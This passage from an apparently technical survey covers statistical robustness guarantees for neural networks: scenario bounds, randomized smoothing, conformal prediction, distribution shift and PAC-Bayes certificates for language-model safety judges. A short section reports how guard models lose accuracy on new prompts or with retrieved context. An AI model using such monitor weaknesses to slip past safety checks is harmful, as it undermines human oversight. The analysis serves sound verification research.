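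At most a fraction ε of the ball has a gradient norm above the sampled maximum, with confidence 1 − (1 − ε)^N. For ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁶, this takes 1,375 points. *Probabilistic robustness analysis* (Tempo, Bai and Dabbene, 1997) derived sample sizes of this type for control systems. Constants for all nine gaps of a ten-class classifier can be fitted from one set of points, with d = 9. The simple formula then requires 4,564 points, and the claim is that at most 1% of the ball exceeds any of the nine maxima.

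The theorem also provides a guarantee for CLEVER, which had neither an ε nor a β. If its 512,000 points are independent, then with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁶ the gradient norm exceeds the largest sampled value on at most 1/37,000 of the ball. CLEVER's fitted endpoint is never below that value, so the same bound holds for it, whether or not the batch maxima follow a reverse Weibull distribution.

But the claim concerns a quantile, a value that the gradient norm exceeds with at most a given probability. L is the supremum, which the norm never exceeds, and it can be much larger than the quantile. For the network with 20 + 20 hidden units that Nazarov and colleagues measured, 150,000 samples support the claim that less than 0.01% of inputs have a gradient norm above 277.2, but the exact value of L is 349.7.

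### Why no certified radius follows

The certificate m / L relies on the slope being at most L at every point on the straight line between the original input and the perturbed one. That line has zero volume, so all of it can lie in the fraction ε of inputs where the slope may exceed L.

In high dimensions, samples can miss the steep part of every path at once. In a ball of radius 1 around a CIFAR image, practically all samples land within 0.01 of the surface. Suppose the margin's gradient norm is 4 in this thin shell and 10 in the inner ball that makes up the rest, and that in some direction the margin falls at the full rate of 10. Getting even one sample in the inner ball would take more than ten trillion draws on average, so in practice the sampled maximum is 4, and the scenario guarantee holds with a great deal to spare. If the margin at the image is 2, dividing by 4 gives a radius of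 0.5, but the network's answer changes at a distance of 0.2.

Drawing more of the samples from near the image would help in this example, but it would only change the distribution that ε refers to, and an adversary need not follow any such distribution.

### From almost all inputs to all of them

Mohajerin Esfahani, Sutter and Lygeros (2013), in *Performance Bounds for the Scenario Approach*, showed what it takes to close this gap. They built on *Worst‐Case Violation of Sampled Convex Programs for Optimization with Uncertainty*, which had asked how badly a scenario solution can break a constraint as well as how often. Applied to the gradient norm, with sampled maximum G and with M again the Lipschitz constant of the gradient, their argument runs as follows:

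1. With confidence 1 − β, the points whose gradient norm exceeds G have a total probability of at most ε.
2. Choose r large enough that every ball of radius r centred in the region has a probability greater than ε.
3. No such ball fits inside the exceptional set, so every point of the region is within r of a point whose gradient norm is at most G.
4. Moving a distance r changes the gradient norm by at most Mr, so L ≤ G + Mr.

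This is the earlier covering bound with r in place of the gap between samples. It has the same weakness, because M cannot be determined from the sample.

It also brings back the dependence on dimension. For a uniform distribution on an n-dimensional unit cube, with distance measured by the largest change in any coordinate, a ball of radius r around a corner has probability rⁿ. The r in step 2 is therefore about ε^(1/n). An ε of 0.01 gives r = 0.1 in two dimensions but r = 0.63 in ten, which is most of the cube's width. Reducing r to 0.1 in ten dimensions requires an ε of 10⁻¹⁰, which takes about 138 billion samples with β = 10⁻⁶. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues think that this exponential growth is inherent in the approach.

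When little is uncertain, the step can work without a very small ε. In their benchmark problem, the only uncertain quantity is an angle, and ε = 0.01 is enough to place the scenario solution's value within 0.089 of the true optimum, which is about 1.414.

The allowance Mr is necessary. In another of their examples, the true answer is 0 and the scenario answer is the smallest of N positive random numbers, so the scenario answer violates some of the original constraints with probability 1, however large N is. Similarly, if the gradient norm reaches its maximum at only one point, the sampled maximum is below L with probability 1.

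*Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety guarantees from data, puts scenario guarantees and guarantees from Lipschitz continuity in separate categories. The four steps above turn a scenario guarantee into a Lipschitz guarantee, which requires a constant that the scenario approach did not need.

### Problems that are not convex

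Training all the layers of a network is not a convex problem, and without convexity the number of support constraints can exceed d. For example, suppose we want the smallest x ≥ 0, and the i-th of N scenarios rules out i − 1 ≤ x < i. The solution is x = N. Removing the i-th scenario moves the solution to i − 1, so all N constraints are support constraints although there is only one variable. *A scenario approach for non-convex control design* (2014) contains another counterexample, in which the number of support constraints has no finite limit.

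The guarantee extends to some non-convex problems. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues show that if a problem amounts to solving m convex problems and picking the best answer, dividing β by m is enough to preserve the guarantee. Twenty yes-or-no decisions produce about a million convex problems but raise the required sample size in the standard example only from 4,764 to 7,536.

For the general case, Campi, Garatti and Ramponi (2018) developed a theory in which the bound depends on the solution that one actually finds. The key quantity is the complexity k, the size of the smallest group of scenarios that would have produced the same solution alone. Unless k is close to N, the guaranteed violation level is very nearly the larger of the two values of ε at which the chance of exactly k heads in N tosses equals β / (Nε). With N = 4,764 and β = 10⁻⁶ this gives:

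| Observed complexity k | Guaranteed violation level |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52% |
| 10 | 0.82% |
| 100 | 3.5% |

For comparison, the convex formula with d = 10 guarantees a bound of about 0.69% before the problem is solved. A bound calculated afterwards can be tighter if the solution turns out to be simple.

Finding k can be hard. Gallo, Zoggia and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints*, point out that one may have to remove scenarios one at a time and solve the non-convex problem again after each removal. Overestimating k is safe, since it only weakens the bound. But k can be as large as N, which makes the bound 100%, and no choice of N in advance can rule this out. Their method avoids the difficulty when the uncertain quantity only shifts the limits of the constraints. With q such limits, at most q scenarios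 determine which solutions the data allow, and counting them requires no optimisation.

The theory holds for any feasible solution, not only a global optimum, as *Computing Essential Sets for Convex and Non-convex Scenario Problems* (2019) points out. In that paper's power-grid tests, the suboptimal solutions violated fewer unseen constraints than the optimal ones. However, the theory requires a consistent rule for getting from data to solution. *Scenario Approach with Post-Design Certification of User-Specified Properties* (Carè, Campi and Garatti, 2026) sets out the conditions: the order of the scenarios must not matter, adding a scenario that the solution already satisfies must leave the solution unchanged, and adding one that it violates must change it. Ordinary network training generally fails the second condition, because an extra example alters the gradient steps even if the network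 already handles it correctly.

The sampled maximum meets all three conditions, so Carè and colleagues' main result applies to it. Their method uses the same data to bound the frequency of a second property that played no part in the design. It adds the scenarios that fail the second property to the count k. Suppose that 100 of 4,764 sampled gradient norms, or 2.1%, are above 3. Then k is at most 100, and with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁶ the norm is above 3 in at most 3.5% of the ball. Repeating this for other thresholds shows how the gradient norm is distributed, which is more informative than the maximum alone but still does not give an upper bound on L.

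### Certificates for systems with random disturbances

In *Training with Hard Constraints*, Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026) use scenario optimisation to fit part of a neural network. They study systems that move continuously under random noise and should reach a goal without first entering an unsafe set. Their certificate is a non-negative function V of the system's state. V must be at most 1 on the initial states and at least B on the unsafe ones, and it must tend to decrease over time everywhere outside the goal and the unsafe set. If V meets these conditions, the system reaches the goal safely with probability at least 1 − 1/B.

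They train a network to approximate such a function and then freeze every layer except the last. The output and its expected rate of change are both linear in the last layer's weights, so each sampled state adds only linear constraints. Finding the weights that give the largest B is therefore a linear program, and the convex theorem applies. Without refitting the last layer, at least one sampled state violated a constraint in every case.

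The table shows their results for a family of test systems, with a million samples and β = 10⁻⁹. The last column is for their other method, which divides the state space into cells and proves the inequalities in each. The two methods ran on different computers.

| State dimension | Units feeding the last layer | ε | Scenario method | Cell-by-cell proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64 | 0.00013 | 92 s | 14 s |
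| 3 | 64 | 0.00013 | 93 s | 640 s |
| 4 | 16 | 0.000056 | 31 s | 4,241 s |
| 5 | 16 | 0.000056 | 31 s | 114,282 s |
| 10 | 64 | 0.00013 | 94 s | not run |

The violation level depends on the number of weights, not the dimension of the state, which is consistent with the theorem. For the ten-dimensional system, the fitted B corresponds to a success probability above 0.9999.

Kong and colleagues state that this probability is guaranteed only if the inequalities also hold in the exceptional set, which can be larger than its probability suggests. In ten dimensions, a cube with sides 40% as long as those of the state space fills only about 0.01% of the volume. They draw 70% of their samples from the ordinary part of the space, so the inequalities could fail throughout such a cube without contradicting ε = 0.00013. The cube could surround the initial states, and every trajectory would then have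 to cross it. A low ε for randomly drawn states therefore does not imply a low probability of failure for the system, because the system's motion determines which states it visits.

### Barriers for reinforcement learning

Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, sample whole trajectories instead of single states. This makes ε easier to interpret, because it is the chance that a run breaks the safety rules. They train an agent by trial and error, and an autoencoder, a network that compresses each observation into a short list of numbers. They fit two linear barrier certificates to these compressed observations, one stricter than the other. A barrier certificate is a function whose sign is meant to separate safe states from unsafe ones. The agent then trains further from starting points that tend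 to lead to states between the two barriers.

With 1,000 trajectories and β = 0.001, they report lower and upper bounds on the probability of a violation:

| Task | After first training | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Ant (a simulated four-legged robot) | 11% to 41% | 9% to 18% |
| CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart) | 21% to 48% | 10% to 15% |

The upper bounds fall considerably, but the formula behind them is too optimistic. Prashant and Easwaran start from a valid theorem for scenario problems that allow some constraints to fail, and derive a shorter expression from it. With one parameter and no failed constraints, that expression gives ε = 0 for any number of trajectories, whereas the theorem gives 0.0069 for 1,000 trajectories. With ten parameters and 100 failed constraints, the expression gives about 0.15 and the theorem about 0.21. The theorem also requires a convex problem,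 and theirs may not be convex, because the set of states over which they optimise depends on the barrier they are fitting.

The barriers help locate the risky states, but one can bound how often a finished policy fails without them, by running the policy on 1,000 fresh trajectories and counting the failures. This test doesn't fit anything to the data, so neither convexity nor the number of parameters matters.

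## What can statistical verification establish?

The simplest kind of statistical verification is to run a finished policy on fresh trajectories and count its failures. This treats the system as a black box and needs neither a Lipschitz constant nor a bound on curvature. But the count bounds the failure rate only for the distribution the trials came from. Randomized smoothing turns the same kind of count into a certified radius, because it builds a new classifier whose smoothness follows from a theorem.

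### Counting failures

Suppose a system fails on k of n independent trials. The exact upper bound on its failure probability, named after Clopper and Pearson, is the value of p that solves

Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)^(n−i) = β, summed over i from 0 to k.

The left-hand side is the chance of seeing k or fewer failures when the true failure probability is p. For any larger p, that chance is below β, so the bound is wrong with probability at most β.

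With no failures, the equation reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ = β, which is the scenario formula for a single variable. For β = 0.05, the solution is p ≈ 3/n, because ln 20 ≈ 3. A thousand runs without a failure therefore put the failure rate below 0.3% with 95% confidence. One failure in a thousand runs raises the bound to 0.47%, and ten raise it to 1.7%.

The formula assumes that the system and the number of trials were fixed in advance. A system that fails on 0.3% of runs has a 5% chance of completing a thousand runs without a failure. If a team tests twenty such batches, making changes between them that don't affect the failure rate, it has a 64% chance of getting at least one batch with no failures. Reporting only that batch would be misleading.

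Statistical verification needs many runs to establish a very low failure rate. Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a billion runs takes about three billion runs without a failure.

### Splitting a rare failure into common steps

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, estimate such probabilities with far fewer evaluations. They use multilevel splitting, a technique that physicists developed around 1950 to study particles passing through shielding. It requires a score s(x) that is negative for safe inputs and reaches zero when the property fails. For a classifier, s is the margin with its sign reversed. With the settings of their first experiment, the algorithm runs as follows:

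1. Draw 10,000 inputs from the chosen distribution and compute their scores.
2. Set a level at the score that the top 10% reach, or at zero if that is lower. Multiply a running estimate, which starts at 1, by the share of inputs at or above the level.
3. If the level is zero, return the running estimate. If the estimate has fallen below a preset minimum, return zero.
4. Discard the inputs below the level and copy the others at random until there are 10,000 again.
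5. Move each copy through 1,000 small random steps, rejecting any step that takes its score below the level. This spreads the copies over the region above the level.
6. Go back to step 2 with the new scores.

A failure probability of 3 × 10⁻⁷ is then the product of six factors of 0.1 and a final factor of 0.3, each of which is easy to estimate from 10,000 inputs. The number of evaluations grows with the number of factors. Estimating a probability of 10⁻¹² this way takes roughly 100 million evaluations, while plain sampling would need three trillion to expect three failures.

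Webb and colleagues tested splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already shown that 172 of 500 properties of this network could fail and the other 328 could not. Splitting found a failing input for all 172, typically in about three seconds. Plain sampling with 10 billion inputs took about three minutes per property and missed eight of the 172. Both methods returned zero for the 328 properties that could not fail. Webb and colleagues also ran splitting on an image classifier with about two million parameters, where its estimates agreed with those from plain sampling for the failures that plain sampling could measure.

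Each failing input that multi-level splitting finds proves that the property can fail, but the estimated probability of failure has no comparable guarantee. The estimate is provably correct on average if the inputs at every level are perfect random draws from those that score above that level and the score has a continuous distribution. In practice, they are copies of earlier inputs, changed by a limited number of random steps, and Webb and colleagues found that some settings biased the estimates. Their error bars come from 30 repeated runs, so they would not reveal an error that all the runs share.

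An isolated failure region could cause such an error. Suppose a region with probability 10⁻⁸ is surrounded by inputs with very low scores, while higher but harmless scores occur elsewhere. The first 10,000 inputs have a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting the region. If they miss it, the later levels concentrate on the inputs with harmless scores, and the small steps cannot cross the low-scoring inputs to reach the region. A billion plain samples would hit the region about ten times.

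A result of zero therefore has no β. In one experiment the preset minimum was about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰⁹, a rate that no feasible number of plain trials could confirm. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* mentions the method as a more efficient way to estimate robustness to noise, but does not use it because it appears to lack formal high-probability guarantees. Webb and colleagues recommend it for failures that arise by chance. An adversary needs only one failing input, which may belong to a set of probability zero.

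### Proved bounds with random inputs

*PROVEN* bounds the probability of failure without drawing any samples. It starts from existing verification methods, which use the network's weights to find a linear function that lies below the margin throughout a box around the input:

g(x) ≥ A · x + d whenever each coordinate of x is within r of x₀.

Let μ = A · x₀ + d be the value of this linear function at the original input. In the worst case, every coordinate moves by r in the harmful direction, and the function falls by r times the sum of the absolute values of A's entries. An ordinary certificate requires μ to be larger than this drop.

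Random perturbations rarely line up in this way. If the coordinates move independently and symmetrically within the box, Hoeffding's inequality gives

P(failure) ≤ exp(−μ² / (2r²‖A‖₂²)).

For a failure probability of 0.0001, μ has to be at least 4.29 · r · ‖A‖₂. If A has 784 equal entries of size a, the worst-case condition is μ > 784ar and the probabilistic one is μ ≥ 120ar, so the probabilistic condition would allow a radius 6.5 times larger.

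The gains in the experiments were much smaller, between 1.6% and 79%, because a larger box also makes the linear bound looser. For a five-layer CIFAR network, the worst-case radius was 0.00228 and the radius at a failure probability of 0.01% was 0.00264. Allowing failure on up to 95% of perturbations raised the radius only to 0.00265, because the linear bound had become the limiting factor.

This certificate has a violation level but no confidence failure, because it uses no samples that could be misleading. But it depends on the assumed distribution. If all the pixels move together, as they may when the lighting changes, Hoeffding's inequality does not apply. In the extreme case where the noise is either the worst corner of the box or its opposite, the failure probability can be one half.

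*PROVEN* also gives a formula for Gaussian noise, which can be correlated between pixels. But Gaussian noise has no maximum size, and the linear bound holds only inside the certified box. The paper limits each pixel's standard deviation to a third of the worst-case radius, so the noise in a single pixel stays within that radius 99.7% of the time. If 784 pixels have independent noise at this limit, all of them stay within the radius in only about 12% of noisy images. The formula must therefore account for noise that leaves the box.

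### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing also uses Gaussian noise, but the verifier adds the noise deliberately. Let f be any classifier. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f would choose most often for x plus noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. If f chooses the leading class A with probability p_A, and every other class with probability at most p_B, then *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* proves that g keeps its answer within the Euclidean radius

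R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a fraction p of the standard normal distribution lies, so that Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.975) = 1.96. Since p_B is at most 1 − p_A, one can use the simpler R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A). With two classes, the proof goes as follows:

1. Move the input by δ. The cloud of noisy copies moves with it, and the probability of class A changes.
2. Among all classifiers that choose A with probability p_A at the original input, find the one for which the probability falls furthest. An argument like the Neyman–Pearson lemma from hypothesis testing shows that this classifier has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ.
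3. For this classifier, the probability of A after the move is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ).
4. This is above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is below σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A), so A still wins the vote. Every other classifier does at least as well.

The result is another case of m / L. Later work showed that Φ⁻¹(p_A), as a function of the input, has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ for any f. The answer can change only when Φ⁻¹(p_A) reaches zero, so this quantity is the margin, and dividing it by 1/σ gives the radius. The constant comes from the noise, so nobody has to estimate it. A spike in f affects the vote only through the share of noisy copies that land on it.

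Only the margin requires sampling, and p_A is the probability of a yes-or-no event, so the Clopper–Pearson method gives an exact lower bound on it. The algorithm first uses a small sample to guess the leading class. It then runs f on n new noisy copies and counts how many receive that class. Suppose all 100,000 copies agree and β = 0.001:

1. The lower bound on p_A is 0.001^(1/100,000) = 0.999931.
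2. Φ⁻¹(0.999931) is 3.81.
3. The certified radius is 3.81σ, or about 1.9 for σ = 0.5.

This is the largest radius that 100,000 copies can certify at this β, even if f gives the same answer everywhere. More copies raise the limit slowly:

| Noisy copies, all agreeing | Certified radius |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ |

If 1% of the 100,000 copies disagree, the radius falls to about 2.29σ.

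The certificate covers adversarial perturbations because the adversary cannot influence the sampling distribution. The verifier chooses the Gaussian and generates the noise, so the samples match the distribution in the theorem. The theorem then applies to every δ within the radius, including the worst one.

### The price of smoothing

The certificate applies to the vote g, not to the underlying network f. A single point has zero probability under Gaussian noise, so f could give any answer at the input itself without affecting the vote. A company therefore has to deploy g to keep the guarantee, which requires many evaluations of f for every answer and still leaves a small probability of error. An adversary inside the certified radius can also bring the two leading classes close to a tie, in which case a vote over a limited number of noisy copies of the input may end without an answer.

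Certification with 100,000 copies took Cohen and colleagues 15 seconds for a CIFAR image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet image. An ordinary prediction on ImageNet with 100 copies took 0.15 seconds. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) use 2,000 evaluations per image as their standard of comparison and consider even this too much computation for many uses. With 2,000 evaluations and β = 0.001, the radius can be at most about 2.7σ.

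Smoothing also reduces accuracy. Noise with σ = 0.25 moves an ImageNet picture by a distance of about 97, although the largest radius that 100,000 copies can certify at this noise level is 0.95. A network trained only on clean pictures may not recognise such noisy ones. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) lists heavy sampling and the need for a base model trained for noise or robustness as smoothing's two main limitations. With σ = 0.25 and noise-trained networks, Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifier was correct on 67% of ImageNet pictures, and both correct and certified at radius 0.5 on 49%. For a radius of 3 they needed σ = 1, and the classifier was then correct on 44% of pictures, and both correct and certified at radius 3 on 12%.

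### Certified and observed radii

Attacks on smoothed classifiers often fail even with perturbations well beyond the certified radius. Delattre and colleagues investigated this gap in 2025 and found two steps in the standard calculation that make the certified radius smaller than it needs to be.

The first is the treatment of the other classes. The simple formula σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A) certifies nothing if p_A is at most one half, even if the remaining votes are spread over many classes. With p_A = 0.45 and p_B = 0.1, the full formula gives a radius of 0.58σ. But the full formula needs bounds on several probabilities that all hold at once. The usual method divides β by the number of classes, which is 1,000 for ImageNet, and so widens every confidence interval. Some earlier methods divided β by two, but Delattre and colleagues show by counterexample that this does not preserve the stated confidence.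 Their method uses a preliminary sample to merge the unlikely classes into one group. It typically divides β by only three to five, and the certificate remains valid.

The second loss comes from the worst case in the proof, a classifier that jumps from one answer to the other at a flat boundary. A network whose output probabilities have Lipschitz constant L cannot jump, because going from 0 to 1 takes a distance of at least 1/L. Delattre and colleagues prove a larger radius for such networks. With σ = 0.12 and L = 4, the constant that divides the margin falls from 1/σ = 8.3 to about 7.0 where p_A is near one half, so the radius grows by about 18%. With L = 40, the radius grows by only 0.2%, because the transition is much narrower than the noise.

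The guarantee for the larger radius is conditional because it depends on a value of L estimated by gradient ascent. The standard radius is valid whatever L is. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, the adjusted radii brought the calculated accuracy closer to the accuracy measured under attack. They also warn that a stronger attack would lower the measured accuracy, so part of the gap may be due to weak attacks.

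### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction bounds a quantity such as a prediction error for the next case that a system will meet. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, survey its use for systems with learned components. The method starts with K calibration cases and computes a score for each, for example the distance between a network's estimate of a car's position and the true position. For a failure probability δ, it sorts the scores and takes

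C = the ⌈(K + 1)(1 − δ)⌉-th smallest score,

where the brackets mean rounding up. The new score is then at most C with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof relies only on ranks. If the new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that reordering all K + 1 cases would not change their joint distribution, then the new score is equally likely to take any position in the sorted list. With 99 calibration cases and δ = 0.05, C is the 95th smallest score, and the new score has at least a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest of the 100.

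Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) applies the method to components that keep a controller's actions safe, and notes that the method needs no assumption about the data or the model beyond exchangeability. Exchangeability fails if an adversary chooses the new case or if the conditions of use change.

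Nineteen calibration cases are enough for a finite bound at δ = 0.05, while δ = 0.0001 requires 9,999. Because δ averages over the calibration cases as well as the new one, it combines two risks that the binomial bound treats separately. With δ = 0.05 and 99 calibration cases, the actual coverage varies around 95% from one calibration set to another, with a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points. With 999 cases, this falls to 0.7. Lindemann and colleagues also describe versions that set a separate probability β for misleading calibration data and use a higher quantile. If C is the largest of the K scores, this stronger guarantee is the same as the zero-failure bound.

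Robustness certificates can also take less computation if they only need to hold on average over future inputs. Zargarbashi and colleagues replace most of the smoothing calculation with a quick test that needs one noisy evaluation, and calibrate its threshold on clean images. They guarantee that, on average, at most 5% of future inputs are both approved by the test and misclassified because of an adversarial perturbation. In their simplest version, with a perturbation radius of 0.14 and a noise level of σ = 0.5, they calibrate to a failure rate of about 2.7%, because the smoothing theorem proves that a perturbation of that size can raise this rate to at most 5%.

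On ImageNet, 56% of images passed the standard version of the test, which used 51 evaluations per image, 50 of them to choose the label. Full smoothing certified 70% with 2,000 evaluations per image. The new guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the perturbation, but not if the adversary also chooses the image.

### Conformal bounds in control systems

A conformal bound can replace an unproved constant in a safety argument. In an example from Lindemann and colleagues, a robot has to come within 0.6 of two places whose positions it knows only from noisy sensors. Calibration gives a bound C that covers both sensor errors with probability 95%. The planner keeps the robot within 0.6 − C of the reported positions at the required times, so by the triangle inequality the robot is within 0.6 of the true positions whenever the bound holds. In 500 repetitions with calibration sets of 100, 500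 and 1,000 cases, the bound held 96.3%, 94.7% and 95.7% of the time.

The method also applies directly to a network's outputs. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) describes how to sample perturbed inputs, score the resulting outputs, and construct a box that contains the output for a new random input with a stated probability. The box may leave out rare outputs, however far away they are. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) makes the same point about the set of all states a system can reach. A conformal set contains a future sample with the stated probability, but it need not be close to that full set.

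Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, use statistics only for the part of the system that they cannot model. In their first test, a network estimates a car's position from camera images, and a controller uses the estimate to drive the car up a hill. They know the controller and the car's equations of motion, so a reachability program can compute a region containing every position and speed the car could have at each step, given a bound on the estimation error. If the error stays within the bound for the whole run, the car stays within the region. Conformal prediction provides a bound that holds for the whole run with a probability of at least 95%, so the car stays within the region with at least that probability.

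The error depends strongly on where the car is, so Geng and colleagues divided the road into regions with separate bounds and split the 5% failure probability among them. With seven regions, the enclosures were 21% narrower in total than the best ones from time-varying bounds, but computing them took 256 hours instead of 48. On 2,000 test runs, the errors stayed within the regional bounds 95.2% of the time. They had trained the perception network without blurred images and then added blur to the camera. The bounds still held at about the intended rate because the calibration runs contained the same blur as the test runs.

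## Do the guarantees survive a change in the inputs?

A violation level depends on which inputs fail and on how often the sampling distribution produces them. Suppose a network takes one number between 0 and 1 and fails only above 0.999. If inputs are drawn uniformly from that range, the violation level ε is 0.001. If a later user's inputs are instead uniform between 0.99 and 1, the network fails on 10% of them.

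*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) reports a drop of this kind in guard models, which label prompts as harmful or harmless. Qwen3Guard-8B correctly labeled 91.0% of prompts from public datasets but only 33.8% of 145 new ones. Young suspects that the public prompts had leaked into its training data. The mix of prompts may also contribute to the gap, since 135 of the new prompts are harmful while the public ones include many harmless ones. The new set is also small, so its result has a margin of error of 8.2 points. Whatever the cause, the accuracy measured on the public prompts clearly did not carry over to the new ones.

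Such a shift can happen without an attacker. Many products add retrieved documents to a model's context, and *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) shows that this alone changed an average of 10.9% of guard models' verdicts on prompts and 8.4% of their verdicts on responses.

### Two transfer rules

Let P be the old distribution, Q the new one, and A the set of inputs at which the property fails, with P(A) ≤ ε. Two simple rules carry the guarantee over to Q:

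- If Q gives no event more than κ times its probability under P, this holds for A in particular, so Q(A) ≤ κε.
- The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event. If it is at most τ, then Q(A) ≤ ε + τ.

With ε = 0.001 and κ = 50, the first rule bounds failures at 5% of the new inputs. In the opening example κ is 100, and the rule's bound of 10% equals the actual failure rate, so no better bound is possible from κ and ε alone. The confidence failure β stays the same, because both rules always hold when P(A) ≤ ε.

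One can also use the first rule to set ε in advance. Guaranteeing at most 1% failures under any Q with κ = 50 requires ε = 0.0002. At 95% confidence, this takes about 15,000 trials without a failure, instead of the 300 needed for ε = 0.01. *On the risk levels of distributionally robust chance constrained problems* (2024) extends scenario guarantees to whole families of distributions by adjusting the permitted violation level.

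κ grows quickly in high dimensions. If each of 41 independent coordinates has a density up to 1.1 times its old value, κ can reach 50, and with 100 coordinates it can reach about 13,800. For a Gaussian whose mean moves by a tenth of its standard deviation, no finite κ exists, because the ratio of the densities grows without limit in the tail. The total variation distance is only 0.04, so the second rule raises the bound from ε = 0.1% to 4.1%. Someone who knows both distributions are Gaussian can prove a much tighter bound of 0.14%. Randomized smoothing relies on this sharper calculation, which is possible because the verifier generates the noise and so knows its distribution.

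κ is usually unknown. It is the largest value of a ratio of densities, so an estimate from samples may be too low, as with L. Anyone with plenty of data from Q would do better to test the system on those data directly.

### Inputs that an attacker chooses

If an attacker always submits the same input x*, the attacker's distribution Q gives x* probability 1. If P is continuous, it gives x* probability 0, so no finite κ exists, τ is 1, and neither rule provides a guarantee.

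A text prompt can have a positive probability p under P, but this barely helps. In that case κ is 1/p, so the first rule gives ε/p, which is below 1 only if p is larger than ε. But a prompt with probability larger than ε cannot belong to A, because A has a total probability of at most ε.

The gap between random and chosen inputs is easy to calculate for a linear classifier. Suppose perturbations of a CIFAR image, which has 3,072 values, are drawn uniformly from a ball of radius r. If the decision boundary is 0.056r from the image, only about 0.1% of them cross it, according to a formula in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025). An attacker who moves the image straight toward the boundary needs only 5.6% of the permitted length to reach it. If the boundary is 0.2r away, the chance that a random perturbation crosses it is below 10⁻²⁶, according to a bound in *Analysis of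 classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015).

A guarantee covers chosen perturbations only if the property includes the worst case, as in "no perturbation within r changes the answer". The violation level then applies only to the images, and the claim about perturbations needs a proof.

### Uniform samples near the surface

Even without an attacker, uniform samples from a high-dimensional ball may not match the deviations that occur in use. Nearly all such samples, including CLEVER's, lie near the ball's surface. Chen, Zhou and Aravena (2007) call this concentration the surface effect in *A Statistical Theory for the Analysis of Uncertain Systems*. If the lengths of the real deviations are spread evenly between 0 and the ball's radius r, half of them are shorter than r/2. In 50 dimensions, the probability that a uniform sample is that short is only about 10⁻¹⁵.

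The mismatch can make a system look either too dangerous or too safe. One of their examples has 50 dimensions and a system that fails for deviations of length 0.5 to 0.55, and again from 0.9 upwards. The failure rates below follow from their formulas:

| Largest deviation sampled | Uniform in the ball | Random direction, uniform length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 99.1% | 9.1% |
| 0.9 | 0.000000002% | 5.6% |

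The last column shows their remedy, which draws a random direction and, separately, a length uniformly between 0 and the maximum. They prove that the lowest success rate over all maximum lengths up to r is valid for the sampled distribution and for every other one in which all directions are equally likely and longer deviations are no more likely than shorter ones.

Those two conditions may suit modelling errors that engineers have tried to keep small, but they don't suit an attacker, who picks the direction of the change. Gaussian samples also show the surface effect. *Persistent Classification* (2024) points out that in n dimensions they concentrate near a sphere of radius σ√n, so covering several distances requires several values of σ.

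### Samples that have already shaped the model

The formulas for counting failures assume a model fixed in advance, so they do not apply to samples used to train or select it. Training searches through a huge number of candidate models, and a network that has memorised its training samples can pass on all of those samples and fail everywhere else.

Fresh test data solve the problem, at the price of labelled examples that nobody can use for training. The alternative is to reuse the samples and pay a complexity penalty. The number of decision variables plays this role in the scenario theorem. For networks, a simple version works as follows:

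1. Before seeing the data, fix a code that describes each possible model h by a string of |h| bits, with no string forming the beginning of another.
2. Give each model a share β · 2^(−|h|) of the confidence failure. For any such code, the shares add up to at most β.
3. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true error rate of h is at most its observed rate on n samples plus √((|h| · ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / 2n), except with a probability equal to its share.
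4. With confidence 1 − β, all these bounds hold at once, so the bound holds for whichever model the training produces.

Choosing the best of K settings on the same data adds log₂ K bits, rounded up. Choosing among a thousand settings therefore adds only 10 bits, while describing all the weights of a large network takes billions.

### Certificates for language model judges

*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) makes this penalty small enough for the guarantee to be useful. PAC-Bayes bounds generalise the argument above, and a judge here is a language model that labels prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. The method starts from existing guard models and trains only a tiny add-on. For a judge with eight billion parameters, the smallest add-on has one number for each of 32 layers. Each number is rounded to 2 bits and all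 of them share one 16-bit scale, so the add-on takes 80 bits.

At β = 0.05, the simple formula adds 0.19 to the observed error rate for 80 bits and 792 examples, and 0.01 for 300,567 examples. Lamb and colleagues use a somewhat sharper inequality. The table shows the range over five judges with the smallest type of add-on:

| Benchmark | Examples | Certified error rate, at most | Error rate on test data |
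|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 36.0–39.5% | 14.3–20.4% |
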